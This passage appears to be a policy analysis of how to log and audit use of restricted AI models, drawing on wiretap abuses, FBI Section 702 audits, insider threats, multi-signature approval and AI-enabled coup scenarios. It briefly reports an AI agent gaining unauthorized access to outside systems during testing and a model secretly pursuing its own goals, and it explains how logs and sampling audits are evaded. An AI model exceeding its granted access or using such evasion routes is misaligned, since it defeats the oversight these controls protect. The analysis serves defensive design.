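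Another commenter noted that the only adversaries in the draft are groups of people. Cankaya relies on deterrence, assuming that a state won't cheat if the chance of detection times the penalty for getting caught is greater than the expected gain. An AI model acting on its own might not be deterred by the threat of getting caught, though the taps would still record its traffic.

The taps also only cover buildings that the verifier knows about. A commenter argued that the two states would need a trusted way to track chips, and Cankaya agreed but left this out of the draft as a mainly political problem. Baker and colleagues suggest inspections, suppliers' records, satellite images, financial audits and whistleblowers. These can probably find a secret site with thousands of chips, but a single rack of servers in an ordinary office would be much harder to find. Whistleblowers offer little protection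 in that case because so few people would need to know about the rack.

### How many hidden calls an auditor would catch

Suppose the taps cover every machine that holds the model, and the auditor checks each call in the traffic with a probability of 1%. A hidden call then has a 99% chance of escaping. If the checks are independent, n hidden calls all escape with probability 0.99ⁿ, so the chance that she checks at least one is

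P = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

| Hidden calls | Chance that she checks at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

For 300 calls, 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049, so the chance of detection is about 95%. These figures assume that she recognizes every hidden call she checks.

They also depend on what she samples. If she picks 1% of the hours in the month and checks everything in them, someone who makes all 300 calls in a single hour has a 99% chance of escaping detection. To get the protection in the table, she has to pick calls individually or at least use much shorter periods.

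Under Cankaya's rule for deterrence, a penalty slightly larger than the gain is enough to deter someone from hiding 300 calls, but deterring a single hidden call takes a penalty more than 100 times the gain. For example, someone who could sell one exploit for $1 million would have to expect a penalty worth more than $100 million, which few employees could pay.

Sampling can therefore deter misuse that takes hundreds of calls, such as selling access on the side, searching a country's power grid for weaknesses, or training a rival model on the answers. It does little against someone who needs only one or two calls to get an exploit for one target. To have a 95% chance of catching a single call, the auditor would have to check 95% of the traffic. If there were a few thousand restricted calls a week, an operator could have her check all of them, but she would also have to check the rest of the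 traffic, because someone could disguise a restricted call as something else. The only other protection against a single call is a server that can't answer without logging it.

None of these methods can detect the use of stolen weights. The rerun test slows down a thief who hides weights in the model's answers, but not an employee who carries them out on a disk. Once the thief runs the model on private machines, calls to it don't appear in the operator's log or pass through its taps. The same is true of calls to openly released models of similar ability, such as Kimi K3. If an investigator finds a new exploit in use but no matching call in the log, she can conclude only that the monitored servers probably didn't produce it.

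## What wiretap and intelligence-search audits caught and missed

Governments were trying to reserve dangerous capabilities for approved users long before AI models could write exploits. Phone companies have to be able to tap any line when a court orders it, and US intelligence agencies hold a large store of private messages that their staff may search only for certain reasons. In both systems, somebody is supposed to record each use and somebody else checks the records. These checks have caught tens of thousands of improper searches, but they have missed some uses because nobody had recorded them.

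### Who can switch on a wiretap

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires American phone companies to build interception into their networks. Under section 105, the police can't start a tap alone, because a company may switch one on only with a court order or other lawful authorization, and only if one of its own employees takes part.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the companies, requires them to keep a record of every interception, authorized or not. It has to include:

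- the phone number or circuit,
- the date and time the interception began,
- the officer who presented the authorization,
- the person who signed it, usually a judge,
- the type of interception,
- the company employee in charge, who signs the record and certifies that it is complete and accurate.

An AI operator would need to record much the same things, but the wiretap records are weak evidence. The company may write them after the tap has started, and it decides how long to keep them. The rule doesn't require hashes, outside copies or any other protection against later changes. It also depends on employees' honesty, and one who sets up an illegal tap is unlikely to fill in the form.

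### Athens: taps without a record

In 2004 and 2005, somebody used the interception function in Vodafone's Greek network to listen to about 100 people, including the prime minister, several other ministers and the mayor of Athens. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) reconstructs the case. Vodafone's Ericsson switches could copy a call to a second phone, a function they had received in a software update. Lawful taps were supposed to go through a separate management program that sets up and logs each tap, but Vodafone did not have that program.

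The intruders installed their own software on the switches. It used the copying function directly, kept a private list of numbers to tap, and hid itself from Vodafone's engineers. The copied calls went to 14 prepaid mobile phones.

The scheme was discovered by accident. In January 2005 the intruders updated their software, and some customers' text messages stopped arriving. Ericsson looked into the fault and found the hidden program in March. Vodafone removed it within days, which warned the intruders before investigators could trace them.

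Records that might have identified the people behind the taps were also missing. The switches kept activity logs for only five days. An upgrade that July wiped the access logs on two of the three servers that engineers used to reach the switches, and Vodafone later destroyed the visitors' books for the period under its normal retention rule. The Greek privacy regulator fined Vodafone €76 million. In 2015, a decade after the taps ended, Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for a former official at the US embassy.

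An AI operator could repeat Vodafone's mistake by logging requests only at the website or programming interface that customers use. Requests that reached the model by another route would still be answered, without being logged.

### Brooklyn: records of orders no judge had signed

New York judges approve wiretaps for up to 30 days at a time. In 2015 and 2016, the Brooklyn prosecutor Tara Lenich forged judges' signatures on a series of wiretap orders so that she could listen to a police detective and a fellow prosecutor. She pleaded guilty in 2017 and received a one-year prison sentence in 2018.

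A phone company that received one of her forged orders could fill in every field of the FCC's form, including the judge's name, and the wiretap it recorded would still be illegal. The judges could have recognized the forgeries at once if somebody had shown them a list of the active wiretaps in their names. AUDIT, the system for court surveillance orders, is designed to address this problem.

### Salt Typhoon: spies in the wiretap system

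Salt Typhoon is a hacking group that the US government links to China. By the end of 2024, the White House had counted nine American telecoms companies among its victims. That November, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said the group had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a small number of people in government and politics, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance requests. A list of such requests could show a foreign intelligence service which of its agents American investigators had discovered. Opponents of encryption back doors often cite the intrusion for this reason.

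The damage is hard to measure because the records are poor. Anne Neuberger, then a White House cybersecurity official, said in December 2024 that the intruders had erased logs and that many companies hadn't kept adequate ones, so some details would probably never be known. In January 2025 the government dismissed the members of the board that was reviewing the intrusions. By August 2025 the FBI was saying that at least 200 American companies had been affected.

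In January 2025 the FCC decided that section 105 already required phone companies to secure their networks against unlawful interception, but it reversed that decision in November.

### Accountable wiretapping

Years earlier, in 2009, Sherr and colleagues had shown that a suspect could make a standard American wiretap lose data. The system reports the details of each call, such as the number dialled, over a channel with limited capacity. A phone that generates enough activity can fill it, so some of the details never reach the police.

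Bates, Butler and colleagues responded with *Accountable Wiretapping* (2012). Their system writes wiretap events to an encrypted, tamper-evident log and controls who may read which records. An auditor can check, without listening to the calls, whether the taps followed the procedure. Dan Wallach, one of the designers, had worked with Crosby on history trees.

Such a system would have helped in two of the three cases. Encrypted records would have been of little use to Salt Typhoon if the keys had been kept elsewhere. In Brooklyn, a court that compared the log with its own files could have found taps it had never ordered.

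The Athens wiretapping would have been harder to catch, because the intruders' software was inside the switch and could have avoided any recorder that covered only taps set up through the approved program. To catch it, the recorder would have had to monitor the copied calls leaving the switch, much as Cankaya's network taps would monitor the cables leaving a data centre.

### What the FBI may search for

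The best-documented audits of this kind concern the FBI's searches of messages collected under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 let intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. There were about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect that message too. Analysts can later search the collection, without a warrant, for the American's name, phone number or email address.

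The FBI can search only the messages of targets relevant to its national security investigations, about 3% of all targets. Each search must have a foreign intelligence purpose, be based on specific facts, and avoid returning unrelated material. Since 2018, the law has required a record of every search term that identifies a "US person" (a citizen, a permanent resident, or an American company or association).

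Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division audit these searches. From about 2016 they found a growing number that broke the rules, according to *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), by the department's Office of the Inspector General. Many of these came from batch jobs, in which an analyst runs a list of terms under one justification, so one bad decision can produce thousands of violations. In 2018 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews the programme's rules every year, found that the FBI's practices violated both the law and the Constitution.

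Some searches raised concerns more serious than carelessness. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) lists baseless searches for protesters, journalists, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Auditors could find abuses like these because the FBI's computers had recorded the searches.

### Why the numbers fell

In 2022 the FBI revealed that it had run up to 3.4 million searches for Americans in 2021, according to Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*. The FBI has since switched to counting each search term once, however many times analysts use it. Each reporting year runs from December to November.

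| Reporting year | Search terms for Americans |
|---|---|
| December 2019 – November 2020 | 852,894 |
| December 2020 – November 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| December 2021 – November 2022 | 119,383 |
| December 2022 – November 2023 | 57,094 |
| December 2023 – November 2024 | 5,518 |
| December 2024 – November 2025 | 7,413 |

FBI searches of Section 702 data dropped most steeply in mid-2021, after two changes. The FBI's computers had included this data in every search unless the analyst opted out, and now the analyst had to opt in. The FBI also began requiring a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more terms. Under the old way of counting, searches fell by 93%, from 3,171,012 in the first half of the year to 223,041 in the second, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026).

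That comparison overstates the effect of the reforms. One user had run almost all of the searches in the first half of 2021, in a few very large batches that looked for possible American victims of a Russian cyber threat. The count would have fallen when that work ended, even without the reforms. The year before is a fairer baseline, and the count still fell 86% from that year's total, from 852,894 to 119,383.

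Since June 2023, an analyst who breaks the rules through negligence can lose access until they repeat the training and meet with an FBI lawyer. Repeat offenders face reassignment, and suspected deliberate misuse leads to immediate suspension and an internal investigation. In September 2023, the FBI began requiring analysts to write down their reasons before searching for an American instead of afterwards.

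Congress wrote many of these rules into the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 2024. The act also required a supervisor or lawyer to approve each search for an American in advance, except in emergencies, and required the Justice Department to audit every such search within 180 days.

Nobody has formally studied why the count kept falling after 2022. FBI and Justice Department staff told the Inspector General about the paperwork, "audit fatigue", and colleagues who feared ending up in "FISA jail". But none of the interviewees who ran searches said that they themselves had held back. The penalties probably changed behaviour, though the new default setting and the approval rules may have mattered just as much.

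Officials also worry that analysts now skip searches they ought to run. The Justice Department told the oversight board of anecdotal evidence that some FBI staff were reading through messages by hand instead. Part of the decline may therefore be a shift to manual reading, which leaves no search record for auditors to check.

### What the 98.9% covers

*Section 702 By the Numbers*, a fact sheet the government published in March 2026, gives the FBI's compliance rate as 98.9% but doesn't state what period that covers. The rate covers only searches that the FBI had identified as concerning Americans and that the National Security Division had reviewed.

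The Inspector General's figures are similar but more detailed. The division's lawyers reviewed 9,089 searches that FBI staff had labelled as concerning Americans between 20 April 2024 and 20 April 2025. They found that 127 broke the rules, a compliance rate of 98.6%. The total is higher than the counts in the table partly because it includes repeated searches.

Most of the violations were minor. In 37 cases the analyst had mistyped a search term, and in 13 the search was too broad, mostly because the analyst forgot to apply the approved limits. In 18 cases there weren't enough facts to justify the search. Another 49 searches were otherwise justified but lacked a lawyer's approval.

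This is a large improvement on 2019–2021, when auditors found tens of thousands of improper searches in batch jobs alone. But the Inspector General, who relied on the division's judgement of each search and had only a year of data, declined to conclude that the problem was over.

The audit also depends on analysts' labels. Two teams, one at the Justice Department and one at the FBI, check every search that an analyst has labelled as concerning an American. The Inspector General considered much of this work duplicated, and neither team's check can find a search that an analyst failed to label.

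The division also reviewed about 11,000 searches labelled as concerning foreigners. It found that 66 of them, or 0.6%, concerned Americans, and one analyst working from outdated guidance was responsible for 37 of those. At that rate, every 100,000 searches labelled as foreign would include about 600 for Americans that the full audit would not cover.

### A filter nobody counted

A more serious gap came to light in August 2024 in the FBI's main system for searching Section 702 data. Its "advanced filter function" let an analyst choose a foreign target's phone number or email address, see a list of everyone who had been in contact with it, and pick a name to see that person's messages. Picking an American's name had much the same effect as searching for that American, but the FBI treated it as sorting the results of an earlier search. The system didn't require an approval or a reason, and it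 didn't record each use.

The lawyers who audit the FBI don't have access to this system. They find problems with its functions by watching FBI staff use it during office visits and training. Even a thorough review of the search records could not have revealed the filter, because it left no entries.

The division promptly told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, but took until February 2025 to conclude that using the filter counted as a search. The court described the same distinction in its *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025), writing in a passage quoted by the oversight board that choosing a participant "did not merely involve the sorting of the results of previous queries". The FBI switched the filter off that February. It later brought back a version that records each use as a search and asks for the usual approvals, which the division accepted.

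The filter had been in use since 2014, and nobody can reconstruct how often analysts used it to look for Americans. The counts for 2024 and 2025 are therefore minimums, since the filter was still running for part of each reporting year. Just Security is right that the real totals and the overall compliance rate are unknown.

A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose analysts used the filter u times during the audited year to pick out Americans, and never had the approvals and written reasons that the law required. The true compliance rate would be

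1 − (127 + u) / (9,089 + u)

With 1,000 such uses, the actual rate would be 88.8% instead of 98.6%, and with 9,089 it would be 49.3%. The real number of such uses could be much smaller or larger, but the reported rate would still be 98.6%, because the auditors couldn't count uses the computer hadn't recorded.

The government believes the filter did little harm. The National Security Division thought most uses would probably have met the legal standard if the original search did, because the filter only narrowed the results. The oversight board's staff report likewise described the privacy risk as minimal, since in nearly all cases the analyst could already see the same messages. The board had too few members to vote on the report. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, took a similar view and described the tool as a dropdown menu for narrowing a search.

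The overlap argument is right about which messages an analyst could open, but the rules exist to control when an analyst may single out an American. A lawful search for a foreign target doesn't require anyone to approve that. When a search returns thousands of messages, the filter menu lets an analyst find everything one American wrote, which isn't practical by scrolling. The harm may have been small, since the division found no sign that analysts had used the filter for the most sensitive kinds of search, though without records it had little chance of finding any.

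### The secret opinion of 2026

The problem seems to have continued. The surveillance court's annual opinion on the programme, issued on 17 March 2026, is still secret. The New York Times reported in April that the judge objected to tools agencies had built to help analysts process messages (quoted in The American Prospect, 2026). Citing press reports, the Brennan Center says that the FBI used a filter similar to the one it had switched off, apparently with the Justice Department's approval, and that the National Security Agency and the CIA had similar tools. The court still approved another year of surveillance.

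Wyden (2026), a senator who has read the opinion, told colleagues in June that it describes "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights. People who haven't read it can't judge whether that is fair. The defenders' best argument is that filtering adds little to a lawful search. That argument may also apply to the newer tools, but the court had presumably heard it before objecting.

The government was supposed to publish the opinion within 180 days, by 13 September, but missed the deadline, as Baratta reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (2026). Senators Wyden and Schiff demanded an explanation by 6 November, according to *Senators* (2026), which summarizes a WIRED report. In *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, Laperruque (2026) accuses the administration of breaking the law to hide its misconduct.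 The privacy group EPIC has sued for the opinion.

Congress let Section 702 expire on 12 June 2026, but the agencies can keep collecting until the court's approval runs out, as McDaniel (2026) explains in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*. The Brennan Center calculates that the approval will expire on 17 March 2027.

The 2024 act set the duty to audit every search to end even earlier, no later than 20 April 2026, though the Inspector General had urged the Justice Department to keep reviewing every search for information about an American.

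Some members of both parties want to renew Section 702 before the new Congress takes office, possibly by attaching it to the annual defence bill. That was still undecided on 18 November. According to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026), Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, expects "a very different 702" if the decision waits until next year. He favours renewing it sooner.

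The government argues that delay puts lives at risk. The oversight board reports that Section 702 information from the National Security Agency contributed to 63% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025. The board also credits searches for information about Americans with helping to avert several threats to lives and infrastructure.

Critics want a court to approve these searches. Just Security argues that judges could handle a few thousand a year, and that with a warrant, agents wouldn't have to fear punishment for honest mistakes. A federal district court has ruled that some earlier searches were unconstitutional because the government had no warrant. But a warrant requirement alone wouldn't have exposed the filter, because the FBI would have had no reason to ask a judge for permission if it didn't consider filtering a search.

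### Building an AI log with these cases in mind

The filter shows why an operator has to decide what counts as a use before it builds the log. An employee might open a colleague's saved exploit, search a month of old answers, or ask an ordinary model to summarize them. Any of these can give the employee a working exploit without a new call to the restricted model, so a log that counts only those calls would miss it. If the rules are meant to cover these cases, the software that stores and searches answers needs its own log and approvals.

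The operator and an outside auditor should therefore list every route by which a person can get restricted output, including maintenance tools and internal dashboards. The auditor should then sit beside people as they work, because the Justice Department's lawyers found the filter that way, not by reading logs. She should repeat this after each major software update, because in Athens an update put the copying function on the switches without the program that was supposed to record its use.

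Athens and Salt Typhoon also show that the access system needs as much protection as the model. An intruder who controls the system can create access, and one who can only read it learns which companies are testing which systems. The operator should encrypt the authorization records and store copies of the logs where an intruder can't erase them. It should keep the logs for much longer than the five days that Vodafone's switches did, since victims may discover an attack months later.

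An operator that publishes a compliance rate should explain how it found the uses it counted. A finding that 99% of 9,000 logged calls followed the rules is useful, but it covers only those calls. To draw conclusions about all calls, the auditor also needs a sample from outside the log, such as traffic at the data centre's boundary or requests labelled as ordinary use. The 66 mislabelled FBI searches were found in this kind of sample.

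The FBI's experience also supports simple restrictions that apply to everyone. An AI operator could leave the restricted model off by default, so that staff have to choose it and give a reason before each session. Penalties should distinguish typing errors from deliberate misuse, or staff may avoid the logged system and do the same work another way. If recorded use falls suddenly, the auditor should ask where that work went.

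The overdue opinion shows that a deadline for publishing audit findings needs a consequence for missing it. The officials who missed this one are responsible for the programme the court had criticized. A similar problem would arise if an AI operator's executives could decide when to release the auditor's report. The access rules could instead let the auditor publish directly after a fixed period, or suspend the restricted model until the report is published.

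## Insiders who hold the keys, the logs or the power to approve

An executive who can delay an auditor's report can often do much more, such as dismiss the person who runs the log or tell an engineer to start a server that keeps no log. Other insiders control smaller parts of the system, and a safeguard that stops one of them may not stop another.

### What each insider can switch off

| Insider | Main safeguard | What the insider can switch off |
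|---|---|---|
| Approved user who exceeds the purpose | An auditor compares the targets in the log with the approved list | Very little on the operator's side |
| Administrator of the log or servers | Outsiders hold copies of the log's roots, and trustees release the model's key only to approved software | Alerts, backups, and logging on any server that runs without attestation |
| Holder of a key share | Other holders must act too | Their own check of the log |
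| Officer who approves uses | A second officer must sign, and outsiders can read the authorization later | Their own scrutiny of the request |
| Head of the company or government | People and machines outside the leader's control | Anything run by people the leader can dismiss |

Identity checks don't catch misuse by an approved user, because the login is valid. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, two Twitter employees gave Saudi officials nonpublic information about users, including critics of the Saudi government. A log can show that an employee opened an account's data, but an auditor has to know the employee's duties to see that the job didn't require it. With a restricted model, it is fairly easy to catch a user who probes a system outside the approved list, but if the user tests an approved system and then sells the flaw, the log entry looks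 legitimate.

Administrators can't secretly rewrite entries once outsiders hold the log's roots, but they can stop new entries from being written, so the operator should have different people run the log and the model's servers. Neither measure prevents theft by insiders. A federal grand jury indicted a Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working for two Chinese technology companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested*.

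If opening the model takes any three of five key shares, one holder can do little alone. But the operator has to issue new shares whenever a holder leaves, and the remaining holders have to erase their old ones. Otherwise three former employees could eventually rebuild the key.

An approving officer can misuse the system without forging anything by writing a purpose so broad that almost any call fits it. For example, the purpose "Improve the security of critical infrastructure" would cover an attack on most of a country's power stations.

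AI agents that hold credentials are insiders too. Claude got into the systems of three outside organizations during tests, according to CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing* (2026). An agent should therefore have a short-lived key that works for only one task, and no vote on who gets access.

### Approval by several people

Suppose a company has five approvers. Each has a 5% chance of being corrupt, and whether one is corrupt has no bearing on the others. The 5% is invented, but it shows how much the rule matters. If any one of them can approve a use alone, the rule fails whenever at least one is corrupt:

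1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.226, or about 23%

That is more than four times the risk with a single approver, because each extra person is one more whom an attacker could bribe.

If three of the five must agree, the rule fails only when at least three are corrupt. There are ten ways to pick three people out of five, five ways to pick four, and one way to pick all five, so the probability is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.00116, or about 0.12%

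Requiring more signatures also causes more delays. Suppose each approver has a 90% chance of being reachable in time, again independently.

| Approvals required out of five | Chance that enough are corrupt | Chance that too few are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring approval from three of the five approvers is a sensible choice here. Requiring four makes corruption about 40 times less likely to succeed, but one request in twelve has to wait. Requiring all five also lets any single approver block every request.

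In the 30-day example, there are two officers and both must sign. On the same assumptions, that rule fails through corruption 0.25% of the time and causes a delay 19% of the time. Requiring signatures from three of five officers lowers both rates.

Delays matter because a defender under attack may need the model within the hour, and a company that can't meet such requests will be tempted to create a bypass. A safer exception would let two of the five approvers grant access for 24 hours, alert the other three immediately, and let any of those three revoke it.

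### One employer, one order

The calculation depends on the approvers deciding independently. Five employees of one company may all sign because the chief executive told them to. Suppose there is a 1% chance of such an order and that everyone would obey it. The chance that three-of-five approval fails becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00116 = 0.011, or about 1.1%

That is nearly ten times as high as before. Requiring all five signatures would lower it only to 1.0%, while delaying 41% of requests.

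A leader can also replace people who refuse. In 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned instead and his deputy also refused, but the third official in line carried out the order. Their power to refuse gave no protection because Nixon needed only one of the three to agree.

Sharing software can make approvers less independent, just as sharing a boss can. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, which required several people to sign large transfers. The thieves had tampered with the signing software so that it displayed a routine transaction. People who approve requests to use a restricted model should therefore read them on separate devices, preferably in software from different suppliers.

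A better rule would still require three of five signatures but allow no organization more than two of the five approvers. An order from the chief executive would then secure at most two signatures, and the third would have to come from an outsider. The chance that at least one of the three outsiders is corrupt is 14%, so the overall chance of failure falls to about 0.26%. Besides signing, the outsiders should hold shares of the key, as in the trustee schemes. Changing the list of approvers should take at least as many signatures as approving a use, because otherwise whoever edits the list controls every approval.

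Outsiders from the same country may still not be independent of its government. If a law or an emergency order can compel all five to sign, they provide almost no protection against a head of state.

### Leaders with a model to themselves

The head of a company or government may also have far more to gain than other insiders. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country, including an established democracy.

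The argument starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out policies, so a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. AI systems that did this work and obeyed one person would remove that obstacle. A leader might openly have systems built that way, or have a hidden loyalty trained into systems that an army later buys.

Rising training costs may leave only a few companies at the frontier, and AI that speeds up AI research could increase the leading company's advantage. Inside each company, most employees will probably lose access to the most dangerous capabilities. But a chief executive could demand an unmonitored version of the AI to work faster, and a head of state could demand one on national security grounds. Once AI systems replace the researchers, hardly anyone else would need access. A few leaders could then have capabilities in hacking,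 weapons design and strategy that nobody else has or even knows about.

Insiders could use dangerous AI capabilities to hack military robots, design new weapons in secret, or plan a conventional coup. A small force might be enough, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out. Limits meant to keep these capabilities away from criminals could make this risk worse, unless they also apply to the people at the top.

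Forethought recommends that companies log internal use of their models and check the logs against each person's role to spot work that doesn't fit their duties. Employees, including the most senior executives, should be able to use a model that has no safeguards only through software that logs and monitors them, or with several people's permission. Projects that use a lot of computing power could require more signatures.

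The other main recommendation is to share access to dangerous capabilities. Cyber capabilities would go first to people who secure critical systems, while several parties watch for anyone who exploits flaws instead of repairing them. Auditors, government safety institutes, and people from both the executive and the legislature would also get access, so that no leader has a capability that everyone else lacks. If a capability is too dangerous to share, trusted outsiders should at least be able to monitor its use.

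A leader powerful enough to stage a coup could abolish these safeguards first. Forethought accepts this, but argues that a government can't change a supplier's contract terms on its own, and that many leaders would consider a coup only if an easy opportunity arose. That seems right for logs, within limits. A leader who shuts down a witnessed log warns other people while they can still act, but the threat of later punishment does little to deter someone who expects to control the courts.

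Sharing access also spreads a dangerous ability to people who may leak it or lose it to hackers. If 30 oversight bodies hold an exploit-finding model, thieves have 30 places to steal it from. Letting outsiders see the log is less risky than giving them the model. For cyber abilities, it may be enough, as long as some people outside the leader's control can also use the model.

The argument also assumes AI well beyond what existed in 2025, and some of the routes to a coup require armies that have largely replaced soldiers with machines. In late 2026, several companies have models of similar strength, and openly released models are not far behind. This makes exclusive access less likely for now, but it is weaker evidence about the future because outsiders can compare only the models that companies release.

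*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, covers unreleased models that only the developer can use. It describes two main dangers. An AI system could secretly pursue its own goals while doing the company's research, or people could use internal models to accumulate power without anyone outside the company noticing.

The report recommends tiers of internal access based on need and possibly on security clearance. A dedicated team would monitor use, a separate board would oversee decisions about internal models, and selected employees and government agencies would learn what those models can do. These recommendations are addressed to companies, so a chief executive could adopt them one year and drop them the next. Legal duties would be harder to drop, and some might apply to internal models if courts read "deploy"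 to include internal use. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts, both passed and proposed, and found that the word could usually be read that way.

### A hidden recorder and a break-in

On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer and accused him of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Officials say he was trying to record sensitive conversations about OpenAI's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Ifeng reported in November that he has pleaded not guilty.

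Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarizes the prosecutors' account. OpenAI staff found the recorder around 30 September, plugged into the back of a television and concealed in toilet paper. Its contents were encrypted. Cameras had filmed the accused engineer on several dates near the room, which he had no authority to enter. On 5 October he allegedly went in and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff opened an unattended bag and found a similar recorder along with his wallet and ID.

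TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. A log of model calls would not have helped in this case. The alleged evidence comes from cameras and from a productivity tool that prosecutors say the engineer used to ask about meeting rooms and calendars. An operator that wants to investigate its own staff should keep camera footage and office software records as well as logs of model calls.

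Later that month Cathedral, a security startup founded by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents got in through sales, HR and IT software made by other companies. Cathedral says they reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

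Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of systems, but said customers' conversations, source code and model weights were not exposed. It said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Anthropic also said Cathedral had spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the outside supplier's, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*.

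The two companies disagree about how Cathedral behaved and how serious the findings are. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of overstating the national security implications and not disclosing all of its tests. Cathedral says it looked at as little data as possible. Chowdhary describes the test as part of Anthropic's authorized programme for reporting vulnerabilities, whereas Anthropic said Cathedral had broken the programme's rules, eSecurity Planet reported. Both companies have a motive to present the events in their own favour, since Cathedral sells security services and Anthropic sells a model to security teams.

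Even on Anthropic's account, the intrusion matters for access control. HR and IT systems often determine who counts as an employee and which accounts they get. An intruder who could edit those systems, and not just read them, might add a fake employee or reset an approver's password. The log would then record a valid user and valid signatures. Approvers' signing keys should therefore be kept on separate hardware that the IT department can't reset alone.

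### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place outside evaluators inside the company to "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" and to report incidents (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). That role could include checking a promise about who uses a restricted model.

The first evaluators came from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require some redactions.

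METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first assessment published after that, says that METR could freely share its main conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore see roughly how much is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of evidence that, METR says, often had several plausible interpretations.

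OpenAI followed in November by making agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Before METR's team moved in, Gyges argued that METR had too few staff, wasn't meaningfully independent, and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to sabotage oversight, since METR has published more about its limits than many auditors do. But Gyges is right about authority. Amodei compared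 the evaluators to supervisors placed inside banks, and a bank can't remove its government supervisor.

### What evaluators could sign and check

An embedded evaluator could easily serve as a witness to the log. METR should do this on its own computers, not on equipment that Anthropic supplied. The signed roots should go straight to the public without a redaction review.

OpenAI's four assessors could form a small group of witnesses, just large enough to tolerate one dishonest member. But OpenAI chose all four and could presumably end their access, so at least some witnesses should come from elsewhere. If each assessor signed regularly, readers would still notice an expulsion because that assessor's signatures would stop.

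Monitoring is harder and more valuable. Evaluators with employee-like access are among the few outsiders who could read the log entries for internal tests and research runs, and watch engineers at work to spot uses the log doesn't cover. Six people couldn't read every call, so they would need software to compare calls with authorization records and flag mismatches.

If a monitor found that an executive had used the model without approval, the company might use its current redaction rights to withhold the details as confidential. The contract could name a few facts that the company may never redact or delay, such as the number of calls checked, the number without a valid authorization, and whether any of those came from senior management. None of these facts would help a competitor train a model.

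Each evaluator is also a new insider. If each had a 1% chance per year of leaking secrets or losing control of an account, six evaluators would add about a 6% chance per year that at least one does. That is small beside the risk from a company's own staff, but an evaluator may see the work of many teams, rather than just one as an ordinary engineer does. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so anyone who broke into its systems might learn about two rivals at once.

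The company can limit this risk without hiding what evaluators need to see. Evaluators need to read logs and watch people work, but they don't need administrator rights or shares of the model's key. Anyone who audits approvals shouldn't also grant them. If an evaluator has to test the restricted model, the calls should have an authorization record like anyone else's, and an evaluator from a different organization should check those calls.

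## What providers record today and what a full system would cost

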